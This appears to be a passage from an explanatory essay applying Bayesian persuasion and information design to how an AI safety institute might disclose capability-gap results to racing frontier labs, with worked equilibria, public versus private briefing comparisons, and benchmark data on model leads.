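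The calculation assumes that the institute can measure the gap perfectly. If it cannot, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest treating the most informative test result available as the state itself. Suppose the test reports the gap as "wide" or "close" and is right 90 per cent of the time. Holding back is then worth 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.395 to the lab after a "wide" result and 0.1 × 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.845 after a "close" one. The institute can therefore send the message that leads the lab to hold back after every "wide" result and after 0.395/0.845, or 47 per cent, of "close" results. The lab then holds back with probability 0.73. Better tests therefore help an institute even if it does not plan to publish all its findings.

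### Margins for error

The best rule leaves the lab only just willing to hold back, so a small mistake can make the rule useless. If the lab's gain from holding back in a wide race is 0.50 instead of 0.55, it holds back only if it believes the gap is wide with probability at least 0.667. The 55 per cent rule raises that belief only to 0.645, so the lab always races. If the institute instead reported 45 per cent of close gaps as wide, the probability that the lab holds back would be slightly lower, at 0.725, but the rule would work for any gain down to 0.45.

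Labs may also have their own estimates of the gap. In Bergemann and Morris's version of the example, which involves a bank regulator and a depositor, the depositor has a private signal that is right with a known probability. With the running example's payoffs, a private estimate that is right at most 64.5 per cent of the time does not limit the institute, because it would not change the lab's choice by itself. If the estimate is right 80 per cent of the time, the best achievable probability falls from 0.775 to 0.655, even when the institute knows the estimate and can adjust its message.

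The result is worse if the institute does not know about the lab's estimate. Under the 55 per cent rule, a lab whose own estimate is "close" races even after hearing "wide", because it still puts the probability of a wide gap at only 0.31. The chance of holding back is then 0.455, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure. A lab may well have such an estimate, since one that is close to indifferent has a strong reason to look for more information about its rival. An institute that suspects the lab has good private intelligence should therefore say "wide" in fewer close cases or publish the gap.

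### Why the rule does not mislead the lab on average

Over 1,000 races at even odds, the 55 per cent rule produces 775 reports of "wide", 500 of them in wide races and 275 in close ones. The other 225 reports are of "close", and all of them are correct. After each report of "wide", a lab that understands the rule puts the chance of a wide gap at 0.645, which matches the frequency of 500 in 775. Kamenica describes such beliefs as well calibrated. The lab makes the wrong choice in 275 races, but it knows that it will sometimes do so and has no better choice with the information it has.

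This accuracy depends on the lab knowing the rule. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes sophisticated recipients, who take account of how the information was selected, from naive ones, who do not. A naive lab would believe every report of "wide", so the institute could report "wide" every time, and the lab would lose an average of 0.225 per race. Publishing the rule with the results therefore protects the lab against deception. The institute also has to follow the rule it publishes. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that a designer who can secretly run extra tests and choose which to reveal may lose part of the gain from commitment.

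Even without deceiving the lab, the 55 per cent rule lowers its average payoff to 0, from 0.275 under full disclosure. A lab that understood this would prefer the institute to publish the gap. The lab is still no worse off than if the institute said nothing, and Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that people who are systematically harmed by persuasion are probably not fully rational.

### When the institute cares about more than restraint

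So far the institute has valued restraint equally in wide and close races. But if a careful lab holds back in a close race, a less careful rival may win. Let restraint be worth 1 to the institute when the gap is wide and w when it is close. If wide and close gaps are equally likely, a rule that reports a share q of close gaps as wide is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × q × w. If w is 0.2, the best rule is worth 0.555, only slightly more than the 0.5 from full disclosure. If w is negative, the institute should publish every gap, whatever the lab's prior, because an informed lab already makes the choice the institute wants. The switching prior therefore matters only when w is positive.

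The institute may also care about the lab's own payoff. Moving from full disclosure to the 55 per cent rule raises the chance of restraint by 0.275 and lowers the lab's average payoff by the same amount. The institute should therefore use the rule if it gives restraint more weight than the lab's payoff, and disclose fully if it gives restraint less. Bergemann and Morris point out that, with one lab, full disclosure is always best if the institute's interests are the same as the lab's.

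Revealing everything can be the best choice even when goals differ. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobby group that funds a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the best policy, while the group wants a weighted average of the best policy and its own fixed target. If the best policy has more than half the weight, the group should reveal everything, however extreme its target. Similarly, an institute that wants more safety work than the lab does may gain from publishing, as long as it wants the amount of work to follow the facts closely.

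A lab can often choose how much of its safety work to finish, and its choice may change gradually with its belief p. The best message then depends on the shape of that response. Suppose the institute wants the lab to finish as much of this work as possible, and p starts at 0.5. If the lab finishes a share p² of the work, the average share finished is 0.5 under full disclosure and 0.25 under silence. If it finishes a share equal to the square root of p, the average is still 0.5 under full disclosure but 0.71 under silence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, full disclosure is best when the designer's payoff curves upwards as beliefs change, and silence is best when it curves downwards.

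When a lab's choices are gradual and the gap can take many values, a pass mark may no longer be the best rule. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Persuasion and Matching*, show that under fairly general conditions a designer never needs to combine more than two states in one message, though those two may be far apart. They cite Goldstein and Leitner's design for bank stress tests, in which the regulator puts the weakest banks it wants funded in the same group as the strongest. For an AI institute, this could mean giving some of the closest races the same label as those with the widest gaps. Such a rule would be much harder to explain to a lab than a pass mark, and a lab has to understand the rule before it can respond as the theory predicts.

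## Designing messages for several labs at once

With one lab, the institute only had to work out what the lab would believe about the gap. When two labs receive messages, each also has to guess what the other has heard and will do, so they may respond to the same rule in more than one way.

### The game, the rule and obedience

Bergemann and Morris divide the problem into three parts. The basic game consists of the players, their possible actions, the possible states of the world, the payoffs from each combination of actions and state, and a shared prior. The information structure, in their narrower sense of the term, covers only what the players know before the designer sends anything. The decision rule gives the probability of recommending each combination of actions, given the state and what the players already know.

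In the running example, suppose each lab gains an extra 0.1 if both hold back, perhaps because two careful labs can share safety research. Each lab then has the following payoffs.

| Lab's action and state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, gap wide | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Holds back, gap close | −0.9 | −1 |
| Races, either state | 0 | 0 |

The two labs' decisions to hold back are strategic complements, because restraint by one makes restraint more attractive to the other. The example treats the labs alike, although a leader and a follower would usually have different payoffs.

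With two labs, the obedience condition has to take the rival's recommendation into account. Let a be the action that the institute recommends to the lab, a′ an alternative, b the action it recommends to the rival, and θ the state. Obedience requires that

∑ ψ(θ) × σ(a, b | θ) × [u(a, b, θ) − u(a′, b, θ)] ≥ 0

where the sum covers every state and every action of the rival. The first term, ψ(θ), is the prior probability of the state. The second, σ(a, b | θ), is the probability that the rule recommends a to this lab and b to its rival in that state. Multiplied together, they give the frequency with which the state and the two recommendations occur. The bracket contains the lab's gain from following its recommendation instead of switching to a′, if the rival follows its own. The whole sum is therefore the lab's gain from obeying, added up over all the cases in which it hears a.

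Each combination of lab, recommended action and alternative action has one such inequality. Dividing by the total probability of hearing recommendation a would turn the weights into the lab's posterior beliefs without changing the sum's sign. If labs have private knowledge, each possible piece of knowledge needs its own set of inequalities.

A decision rule that satisfies all these inequalities is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, or BCE. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, proved that these rules produce exactly the outcomes that can arise when players receive information beyond what they already know.

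### From messages to a linear program

A real institute would send scores or reports, not recommendations. But it can replace each message with the name of the action the lab would take after receiving it, much as it could merge the twenty grades in the single-lab case. When there are two labs, each lab also learns less from a merged message about what its rival has heard, so it has fewer opportunities to gain by disobeying the recommendation.

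This simplification turns the search for the best rule into a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. The obedience inequalities are linear in the rule's probabilities because they multiply each probability only by fixed numbers, the priors and payoffs. Any mixture of two obedient rules is therefore also obedient. The institute's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the same probabilities, so it is linear too.

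An analyst would need to enter the following.

| Input | Value in the running example |
|---|---|
| Players | Two labs |
| Actions | Race or hold back |
| States | Gap wide or gap close |
| Shared prior | 0.5 for each state |
| Payoffs | The figures in the table above |
| What the labs already know | Nothing beyond the prior |
| Institute's objective | The average chance that a lab holds back |

The resulting program has eight unknown probabilities, one for each of the four pairs of recommendations in each state. It has four obedience inequalities, and the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

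The set of obedient rules depends on the payoffs and the prior, which are probably the hardest inputs to estimate. It does not depend on the institute's objective, so an institute that cared only about having at least one careful lab would choose a different rule from the same set. The basic method assumes that the rule can depend on whatever the labs already know. An institute that cannot observe this knowledge must either do without it or ask for it and give labs a reason to answer truthfully. Bergemann and Morris show that both options can reduce what the designer can achieve.

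### The best rule for two labs

Under silence, holding back brings a lab at most 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.125, even if its rival also holds back, so both labs race. Under full disclosure, both hold back when the gap is wide and race when it is narrow, whatever each expects the other to do. The chance that a lab holds back is therefore 0 under silence and 0.5 under full disclosure, the same as for a single lab.

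The institute can do better by recommending restraint in every wide race and in a share q of the close ones. Since a lab earns the extra 0.1 only if its rival holds back too, the institute should choose the same close races for both labs. Obedience then requires

0.5 × (0.55 + 0.1) − 0.5 × q × (1 − 0.1) ≥ 0

The largest possible share is 0.65/0.9, or 72.2 per cent. Each lab then holds back with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.722 = 0.861, compared with 0.775 when it did not care what the other lab did.

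The labs' beliefs confirm this. A lab that hears "hold back" puts the chance of a wide gap at 0.5/0.861 = 0.581. If it expects its rival to obey, holding back is worth 0.581 × 0.65 − 0.419 × 0.9 = 0, so it is just willing to do so. A lab that hears "race" knows that the gap is close and that its rival will race, so holding back would cost it 1. Both labs always hear the same recommendation, and the institute can therefore announce it publicly. (If restraint by one lab made restraint less attractive to the other, separate recommendations would be better.)

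Suppose that a lab also loses 2 whenever its rival races, as in the earlier accident example. A lab cannot affect this loss through its own choice, so the obedience inequalities stay the same, but the loss changes which rule the labs prefer. Each lab's average payoff would be −0.675 under full disclosure and −0.278 under the 72 per cent rule. Unlike in the single-lab case, an institute that cared only about the labs' payoffs could therefore have a good reason to hide some close races.

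### When each lab expects the other to race

Obedience guarantees only that a lab will hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Suppose a lab hears "hold back" under the 72 per cent rule but expects its rival to race. Holding back alone is worth 0.581 × 0.55 − 0.419 × 1, or about −0.10, so the lab races. The rival can reason in the same way, so "both race" is also an equilibrium after the "hold back" message. If the labs settle on it, they never hold back, which is a worse result than under full disclosure.

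The institute can avoid this risk with a public rule that makes restraint worthwhile whatever the rival does. Each lab must then gain from holding back without the extra 0.1, so the single-lab limit applies again. The institute can report just under 55 per cent of close races as wide, and each lab holds back with probability just under 0.775. The 72 per cent rule is better only if the institute is at least 90 per cent sure that the labs will settle on restraint, because 0.9 × 0.861 ≈ 0.775.

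The possibility of a bad equilibrium also undermines the argument that recommendations are enough. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, proves that a designer can safely consider only obedient recommendations in every game of this kind if and only if she assumes that the players will choose her preferred equilibrium. In his example, the first player does best by choosing a target action whatever the second does, and the second wants to match the first. If the designer recommends the target actions without telling the players their roles, they may both follow the recommendation or both ignore it. If she also reveals the roles, the first player is certain to choose the target, and the second then follows.

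An institute's explanation can therefore be useful even if it does not change the recommended action. If one lab has strong reasons of its own to finish its safety work, such as a legal duty, telling its rival about those reasons may remove the rival's fear of holding back alone.

### Designing against the worst equilibrium

*On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, 2020) extended the concave envelope from one recipient to several. With several recipients, the designer has to consider what each player believes about the state, what it believes about the other players' beliefs, and so on. The method works under different assumptions about which equilibrium the players choose, including the worst one for the designer. The paper used it to find the best rule for a small investment game under that worst-case assumption.

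*Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) gives a general condition, called sequential obedience, for games in which each player chooses between two actions and the actions are complements. The designer puts the players in a hypothetical random order, which may depend on the state, and does not tell them their positions. Each player must strictly prefer to follow a recommendation of the high action, here holding back, even if it expects only the players before it to do so. The order is used only for the calculation, as the players actually move at the same time.

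In the running example, each lab comes second half the time, so it can count on the extra 0.1 with a probability of one half. The condition becomes

0.5 × (0.55 + 0.05) − 0.5 × q × (1 − 0.05) > 0

The institute can therefore encourage restraint in just under 63.2 per cent (0.6/0.95) of close races. Each lab then holds back with a probability of almost 0.816, even in the worst equilibrium. The result requires a state, such as a wide gap, in which every player would choose the high action whatever the others did.

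A public message cannot achieve this figure. If the institute publicly encouraged restraint in 60 per cent of close races, holding back alone would still be worth about −0.03 after the message, and both labs might race. Morris and colleagues instead use private messages that contain numbers. Applied to the labs, their method would work as follows:

1. In 40 per cent of close races, the institute tells both labs that the gap is close.
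2. In nearly all other races, it draws a whole number at random from a very long range. It gives that number to one lab, chosen at random, and the next number up to the other.
3. In a few wide races, it gives both labs the number 1. It does this often enough that a lab with a 1 is almost certain that the gap is wide.

A lab with a 1 holds back whatever its rival does. A lab with a 2 knows that its rival has either a 1 or a 3, with about equal probability. A rival with a 1 will hold back, so even if a rival with a 3 would race, holding back is worth about 0.625 × 0.55 − 0.375 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.019, and the lab holds back. A lab with a 3 can then reason in the same way about a rival with a 2, and so on through all the higher numbers. Apart from the 1, the numbers give the labs almost no information about the gap, and they affect each lab's choice by changing what it expects the other to do.

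| Rule | Chance each lab holds back, best equilibrium | Chance each lab holds back, worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Public message, just under 55% of close races | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Private numbers, just under 63.2% of close races | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Public message, 72.2% of close races | 0.861 | 0 |

Institutes are unlikely to send out such numbers. In this example, they add only 0.04 to what a simple public rule can guarantee, and they require labs to follow a long chain of reasoning about each other. The result is more useful as a benchmark for how much of the difference between 0.775 and 0.861 an institute could recover without relying on the labs' goodwill.

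The choice of equilibrium matters more when the labs care more about each other's restraint. If the extra payoff were 0.3 instead of 0.1, both labs might hold back in every race under complete silence, since each would then get 0.075. But a lab that held back alone would get −0.225, so silence could also lead both to race every time. An institute that judged silence only by its best outcome would risk getting no restraint at all, whereas a public message could still guarantee 0.775 and private numbers about 0.912.

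When labs have different payoffs, the gap between the best outcome a designer can hope for and the best it can guarantee can be just as wide. In the leading example of Morris and colleagues, two firms face investment costs of 7 and 8. Each gains 3 if the other also invests, and 9 more if the state is good, which happens half the time. If the firms play the equilibrium the designer prefers, an average of 1.9 firms invest, but the same recommendations also allow an equilibrium in which neither ever invests. The designer can guarantee an average of just under 1.5 at most, using a rule under which either both firms invest or neither does.

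The best guaranteed rule provably coordinates everyone in this way if the players' payoffs are not too unequal and the designer does not favour some players too strongly. The rule recommends the high action in all the good states, then adds the bad states in which the players' combined losses are smallest relative to the designer's benefit. Among close races, an institute would start with those in which the labs lose least from restraint, as the pass mark did for a single lab.

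An institute may also be able to respond if labs start to lose confidence. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) analyses coordination games in which a designer can provide information over time. The designer says nothing while players choose her preferred action, but if they begin to lose faith, she releases public information that is inconclusive and affects beliefs unevenly. This policy makes the best achievable equilibrium the only one, and she has no reason to abandon it later. An AI institute could use a similar approach only if it could see labs cutting their safety work and respond before the race was over, so annual reports would probably be too slow.

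*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) also considers gradual disclosure. Its agents assume that as few others as possible will cooperate, so sending all the recommendations at once is generally not enough. The designer may have to release information in stages to let cooperation build up. The incentive condition is again sequential obedience, and the problem remains a linear program.

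### Predicting behaviour without knowing what labs know

The set of Bayes correlated equilibria (BCE) is also useful when nobody is designing the messages. Labs learn about each other from former employees, customers, published papers and sometimes spies, and an outside analyst can seldom tell how much they know. Because the set contains every outcome that some pattern of information could produce, the analyst can use it to find the lowest and highest chance of restraint without guessing what the labs know.

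If the analyst assumes nothing about how much the labs know about the gap, the probability that each holds back lies between 0 and 0.861. This range is wide, but the analyst can still use it to reject a model. If labs held back in 95 per cent of many similar races, nothing they knew about the gap could explain it, and the analyst would have to change the payoffs or the prior.

The range narrows if the analyst knows that labs have at least some information. Bergemann and Morris proved in 2016 that, in general, giving players more initial information shrinks the set of BCE, because they then have more ways to profit from disobeying. The next table applies the method to the running example. Each row gives the least that both labs know, and they may know more.

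| What both labs know | Lowest chance of holding back | Highest chance of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prior | 0 | 0.861 |
| A shared estimate of the gap that is right 80% of the time | 0.218 | 0.672 |
| A public report that describes 45% of close gaps as wide | 0.091 | 0.725 |
| The gap itself | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third row shows how a partly revealing rule can fail when labs receive outside news. Under the 45 per cent rule, the labs hear "wide" in 72.5 per cent of races, made up of 50 per cent where the gap is truly wide and 22.5 per cent where it is close. Suppose outside news then confirms a wide gap in some of these races, 9.1 per cent of the total. That leaves 40.9 per cent where the labs hear "wide" and the gap is wide, and 22.5 per cent where they hear "wide" and it is close. Holding back alone in those cases is worth 0.409 × 0.55 − 0.225 × 1 = 0, so each lab is willing to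 race if it expects the other to. The labs might then hold back in only 9.1 per cent of races, even though the rule was designed with a margin for error.

These figures describe the extremes, and outside news is unlikely to be so unhelpful. But only full publication lets the institute predict what the labs will do without knowing their other sources. An institute that expects leaks, or has little idea what the labs know, might reasonably accept 0.5 for that certainty.

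### How hard the calculation is

Small linear programs are easy to solve, but this one can grow quickly. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) studies the problem for one recipient who chooses among many actions. Its program has one unknown for each state-action pair. If the payoff of each action can vary separately, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions.

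A fast exact method exists for cases in which the actions' payoffs are independent and follow the same distribution. If the payoffs are independent but follow different distributions, calculating the designer's best expected payoff is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Even then, a designer can sample possible states and solve a linear program for that sample. The resulting rule is close to the best one, but the recipient may gain slightly by disobeying it.

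Messages can be harder to design when there are several recipients. Dughmi and Xu cite earlier work by Dughmi that found hardness results even for games between two players with directly opposed interests, a subject he returned to in *On the hardness of designing public signals* (2019). Requiring the same message for everyone can make the calculation harder, because the obedience inequalities alone do not enforce that requirement.

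These limits should rarely matter for a handful of frontier labs. With five labs, three levels of safety work and ten possible gap sizes, there are 10 × 3⁵ = 2,430 unknown probabilities and 30 obedience inequalities, which an ordinary computer can handle. If the state instead records each lab's capability, there are 24.3 million unknowns on a ten-point scale and about 59,000 on a three-point scale. Broad categories keep the problem manageable, and the test scores may not justify finer ones.

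Labs can also vary their safety work by degrees. Smolin and Yamashita (2022) study games in which each player chooses from a continuous range of actions. They show that a disclosure rule is the best possible if the behaviour it produces could also arise in a certain contracting problem between a principal and agents. An analyst can use this result to check a promising rule without dividing safety work into artificial steps.

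## Choosing between public reports and private briefings

In the two-lab example, the best rule always gave both labs the same recommendation, so the institute could announce it publicly. In other races, an institute can get slightly more restraint by privately telling the labs different things. This works only if the labs do not compare what they heard. If the labs already know a lot about each other, no message has much effect.

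### When the messages should differ

Bergemann and Morris's rule is that a designer should inform the players publicly if it wants their actions to match, and privately if it does not.

The institute may itself want the labs' actions to match. If one careless lab can cause a disaster, it matters whether both labs hold back in the same race, not only how often each does. Matching actions can also make recommendations easier for the labs to follow. With complements, as in the earlier two-lab example, the institute can ask for more restraint if both labs hold back in the same races. With substitutes, a lab gains less from restraint when its rival also holds back, so the institute can ask for more if the labs hold back in different races. Public messages therefore suit complements and private messages suit substitutes, at least if the institute cares only about how often each lab holds back.

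Private messages can differ without being opposites. Bergemann and Morris describe a market in which many firms choose how much to produce without knowing demand, and a designer wants to maximise their total profit. In some cases the designer does best by giving each firm its own noisy estimate of demand, with errors that are independent across firms. Total output then follows demand, but the firms do not all expand at once. A similar rule might suit labs that vary their safety work by degrees.

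### Is safety work a complement or a substitute?

One argument that the labs' precautions are complements is that an accident at either lab can harm both. A reckless rival may cause a disaster however careful a lab is, so the lab's own precautions protect it less. A careful rival also lets the lab finish its safety work with less risk of losing the race.

The argument for substitutes is that being careful slows a rival down, so a lab that had almost no chance of winning may now see an opportunity. Safety research can have the same effect, because a lab may be able to copy a rival's published results instead of doing its own research.

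The race model with luck supports either view, depending on which lab is ahead. Suppose decisiveness is 10, enmity is 0.5 and a lab at full safety is considering a small cut. The table shows how much the lab gains for each unit of safety it gives up.

| Lab's capability | Gain if the rival is fully safe | Gain if the rival's safety is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ahead of the rival | −0.73 | −0.30 |
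| Equal to the rival | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 behind the rival | 0.18 | 0.08 |

For a leader or an equal, cutting safety is less attractive when the rival is careful, so restraint is a complement. For a lab that is well behind, cutting safety is more attractive when the rival is careful, so restraint is a substitute. If both labs start at full safety, the change comes where

m × η × (1 − 2P) = 2 − η

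Here m is decisiveness, η is enmity and P is the lab's chance of winning. With the values above, restraint is a substitute when a lab's chance of winning is below 35 per cent.

A real race may therefore be a mixture, in which the leader wants to match its rival's restraint and the follower wants to exploit the leader's restraint. The simple rule about public and private messages does not cover that case, although the linear program does. If the labs are close, which is when the institute worries most, the model suggests that their choices are complements, which favours public messages. But this is only one model, and it leaves out the copying of safety research.

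### A private rule for two labs

To see what private messages can add, suppose that each lab loses 0.05 if both hold back, instead of gaining 0.1, and the other payoffs stay the same. When the gap is wide, holding back now gives a lab 0.5 more than racing if its rival also holds back, and 0.55 more if its rival races. When the gap is close, holding back gives it 1.05 less than racing if its rival holds back, and 1 less if its rival races.

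The best private rule recommends restraint to both labs when the gap is wide. When the gap is close, the institute picks one lab at random, tells it to hold back and tells the other to race. Each lab therefore hears "hold back" in all the wide races and half the close ones, or 75 per cent of the total. After hearing it, a lab puts the chance of a wide gap at 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. It also knows that its rival will hold back if the gap is wide and race if it is close. Holding back is then worth

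2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 × 1 = 0

so the lab is just willing to do it. A lab that hears "race" knows that the gap is close, and races.

A public rule has to ask both labs to hold back in the same close races. If it does so in a share q of them, obedience requires

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × q × 1.05 ≥ 0

The largest possible share is 47.6 per cent, and each lab holds back with probability 0.738. Private messages therefore raise each lab's probability of holding back by only about 0.012, but they greatly change which races labs hold back in.

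| Chance that | Private rule | Public rule | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given lab holds back | 0.75 | 0.738 | 0.5 |
| Both labs hold back | 0.5 | 0.738 | 0.5 |
| At least one lab holds back | 1 | 0.738 | 0.5 |

If one reckless lab is enough to cause a disaster, the public rule is better. At least one lab races in 26 per cent of cases under the public rule, compared with half of all cases under the private rule, which is no better than full disclosure. The private rule is better if the institute mainly needs one careful lab, for instance to complete safety research that everyone can use.

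Suppose an institute values each lab's restraint at 1 and adds a bonus when both labs hold back. The private rule is then better only if the bonus is less than 0.1, and few institutes concerned about accidents would set it that low. Bergemann and Morris cite general results by other economists for players who do not affect each other's payoffs. In that case, public messages are best when each extra player who takes the desired action is worth more to the designer than the last, and private messages are best when each is worth less.

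The loss of 0.05 is the smallest for which a rule of this form is best in the example. With a loss of only 0.02, each lab could hold back in 53 per cent of close races, so both would sometimes have to do so together. (Bergemann and Morris print this condition the wrong way round, as a limit on how large the loss can be. Their formula would then give a negative probability that both players decline to act.)

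Substitutes do have one advantage for an institute. A lab's fear that its rival will race makes restraint more attractive, whereas with complements the same fear could undermine the whole rule. If a lab hears "hold back" under the private rule but expects its rival to race whatever happens, holding back is worth about 0.03 instead of 0. By asking for very slightly less restraint in close races, the institute can guarantee almost the full 0.75 without assuming that the labs trust each other.

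### What happens if the labs compare messages

The private rule works only if neither lab knows what the other heard. If the labs compare messages and they differ, both labs know that the gap is narrow, and both race. If both heard "hold back", they know that the gap is wide. Sharing messages therefore lowers the chance that each lab holds back from 0.75 to 0.5, the same as under full disclosure.

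If the chance that the labs compare messages is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, the public rule produces more restraint on average than private briefings. Comparing messages does no harm under the public rule because both labs have already received the same message.

The leak can also go one way. If one lab secretly learns its rival's message, it holds back only when the gap is wide, while the rival still follows its own recommendation. The average chance of holding back is then 0.625. Each lab has a reason to try this, though this could leave both worse off if both succeeded. If a lab again loses 2 whenever its rival races, its expected payoff is −0.5 if the messages stay secret, −0.25 if it alone learns both, and −0.75 if both labs learn both. This is another example of Hirshleifer's distinction between the private and social value of information, where the information is the rival's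 briefing.

If a race involves complements, leaks can also undo the scheme of private numbers, which relies on each lab's uncertainty about its rival to rule out the worst equilibrium. If two labs compared their numbers and found a 14 and a 15, they would lose that uncertainty, and both could race because each expected the other to.

What an institute tells one lab privately can reach another in several ways. Staff move between labs, and outside contractors may work for more than one. Investors can hold stakes in competing labs, and Google both competes with Anthropic and invests in it. Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum help their members share information about safety risks, and members may find it hard to discuss a risk without revealing what an institute said about it. A state that spies on one lab can pass what it learns to another.

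Cooperation between institutes also means that more people know the results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. Joint tests can improve the evidence, but if two institutes tested unreleased models together, one could keep a briefing private only if the other also kept the results confidential.

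Even without a leak, a lab may be able to guess what its rival heard if it sees the rival hire more safety staff or postpone a release. Over a long race, an institute should probably assume that labs will eventually discover any difference between their briefings. A private briefing is safer when knowing what the rival was told would not help the lab interpret it, as with a briefing about a fault in the lab's own safeguards.

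### How much labs' own knowledge limits the institute

What a lab already believes limits how much even a perfectly secret briefing can influence it. In the single-lab example at even odds, when the lab had a private estimate of the gap that was right 80 per cent of the time, the best achievable chance of restraint fell to 0.655. The next table uses the formulas of Bergemann and Morris to show the limits on what any disclosure rule could make the lab do at other levels of accuracy, assumed to be the same in wide and close races.

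| Chance that the lab's estimate is right | Most close races in which it can be kept holding back | Fewest wide races in which it holds back | Highest overall chance of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.775 |
| 0.7 | 0.465 | 0.155 | 0.733 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.436 | 0.655 |
| 0.9 | 0.155 | 0.718 | 0.578 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The entry of 0.31 in the fourth row comes from treating the lab's two possible estimates separately.

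1. If the lab's own estimate is "wide", holding back is worth 0.8 × 0.55 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.24. The lab holds back without any help, so the institute can recommend restraint in all these cases. They make up 20 per cent of close races.
2. If its own estimate is "close", the institute can recommend restraint whenever the gap is really wide and in a share r of the cases in which it is close. The lab obeys if 0.2 × 0.55 − 0.8 × r ≥ 0, so r can be at most 0.1375. Such cases make up 80 per cent of close races, and 0.8 × 0.1375 = 0.11.

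The total is 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.31. As the estimate improves beyond the earlier threshold of 64.5 per cent, the institute loses influence, so it cannot produce as much restraint in close races and a badly designed rule can do less harm in wide ones.

These limits all optimistically assume that the institute sees the lab's estimate. If it cannot, and the estimate is 80 per cent accurate, the institute can get the lab to hold back with a probability of at most about 0.59. The best rule is then to send a strong message in 58 per cent of wide races and 8 per cent of close ones, and a weak message in the rest. The lab always holds back after the strong message, but after the weak one it does so only if its own estimate is "wide".

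In a private briefing, the institute can ask the lab what it knows before disclosing anything, but asking does not always produce a better result. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, study a designer who offers a menu of disclosure rules and lets each recipient choose one by reporting its type. They prove that this step makes the best rule for one recipient easy to compute, when otherwise even a rough approximation can be too hard to compute. However, Bergemann and Morris show that asking makes no difference with one player, two actions and two states, as in this example, because the player can misreport its estimate to get the message it prefers.

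Asking can help when there are more actions, states or players. In one of Bergemann and Morris's examples, the designer asks the better-informed of two players for its estimate and bases both players' recommendations on it. These players do not affect each other's payoffs, and Castiglioni and colleagues make the same assumption when they extend their method to several recipients. Labs in a race do affect each other's payoffs, so a lab with good intelligence about its rival would have little reason to let the institute pass that intelligence on.

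### What labs can see of released models

No source measures how accurately labs estimate each other's capabilities, but public tests give some idea. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

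Leads have usually been much shorter. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which covers Epoch's record up to mid-2026, reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. The count is of models, so some changes may have been between two models from the same company, and rival labs may overtake each other less often than every seven weeks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored about two points more than the company's GPT-5.3 Codex, released a month earlier, which already scored slightly above Anthropic's and Google's February models.

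The index is better at showing that the leaders are close than at showing who is ahead. In Epoch's mid-2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a gap of 0.3 points is about a week of progress. But the uncertainty ranges are far wider than the gap, at 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158.2 to 169.2 for Claude Fable 5. Some of the uncertainty probably affects both scores equally, so the difference between them may be better known than the ranges suggest. Even so, small differences are unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro is half a point ahead of GPT-5.4 in one edition of the index and more than a point behind in another.

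Other developers are further back. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. The two figures do not match well, because at 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take more than six months. An institute could therefore give labs different impressions of the same gap by publishing it in points or in months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

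The size of a gap also depends on which ability the test measures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each required a specific cyber skill, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

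The lag had narrowed, but AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would soon match the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The later joint test of Kimi K3 gives some reason to doubt that they would, since The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. AISI also says that its figures, which cover only cyber skills, support no conclusion about other abilities.

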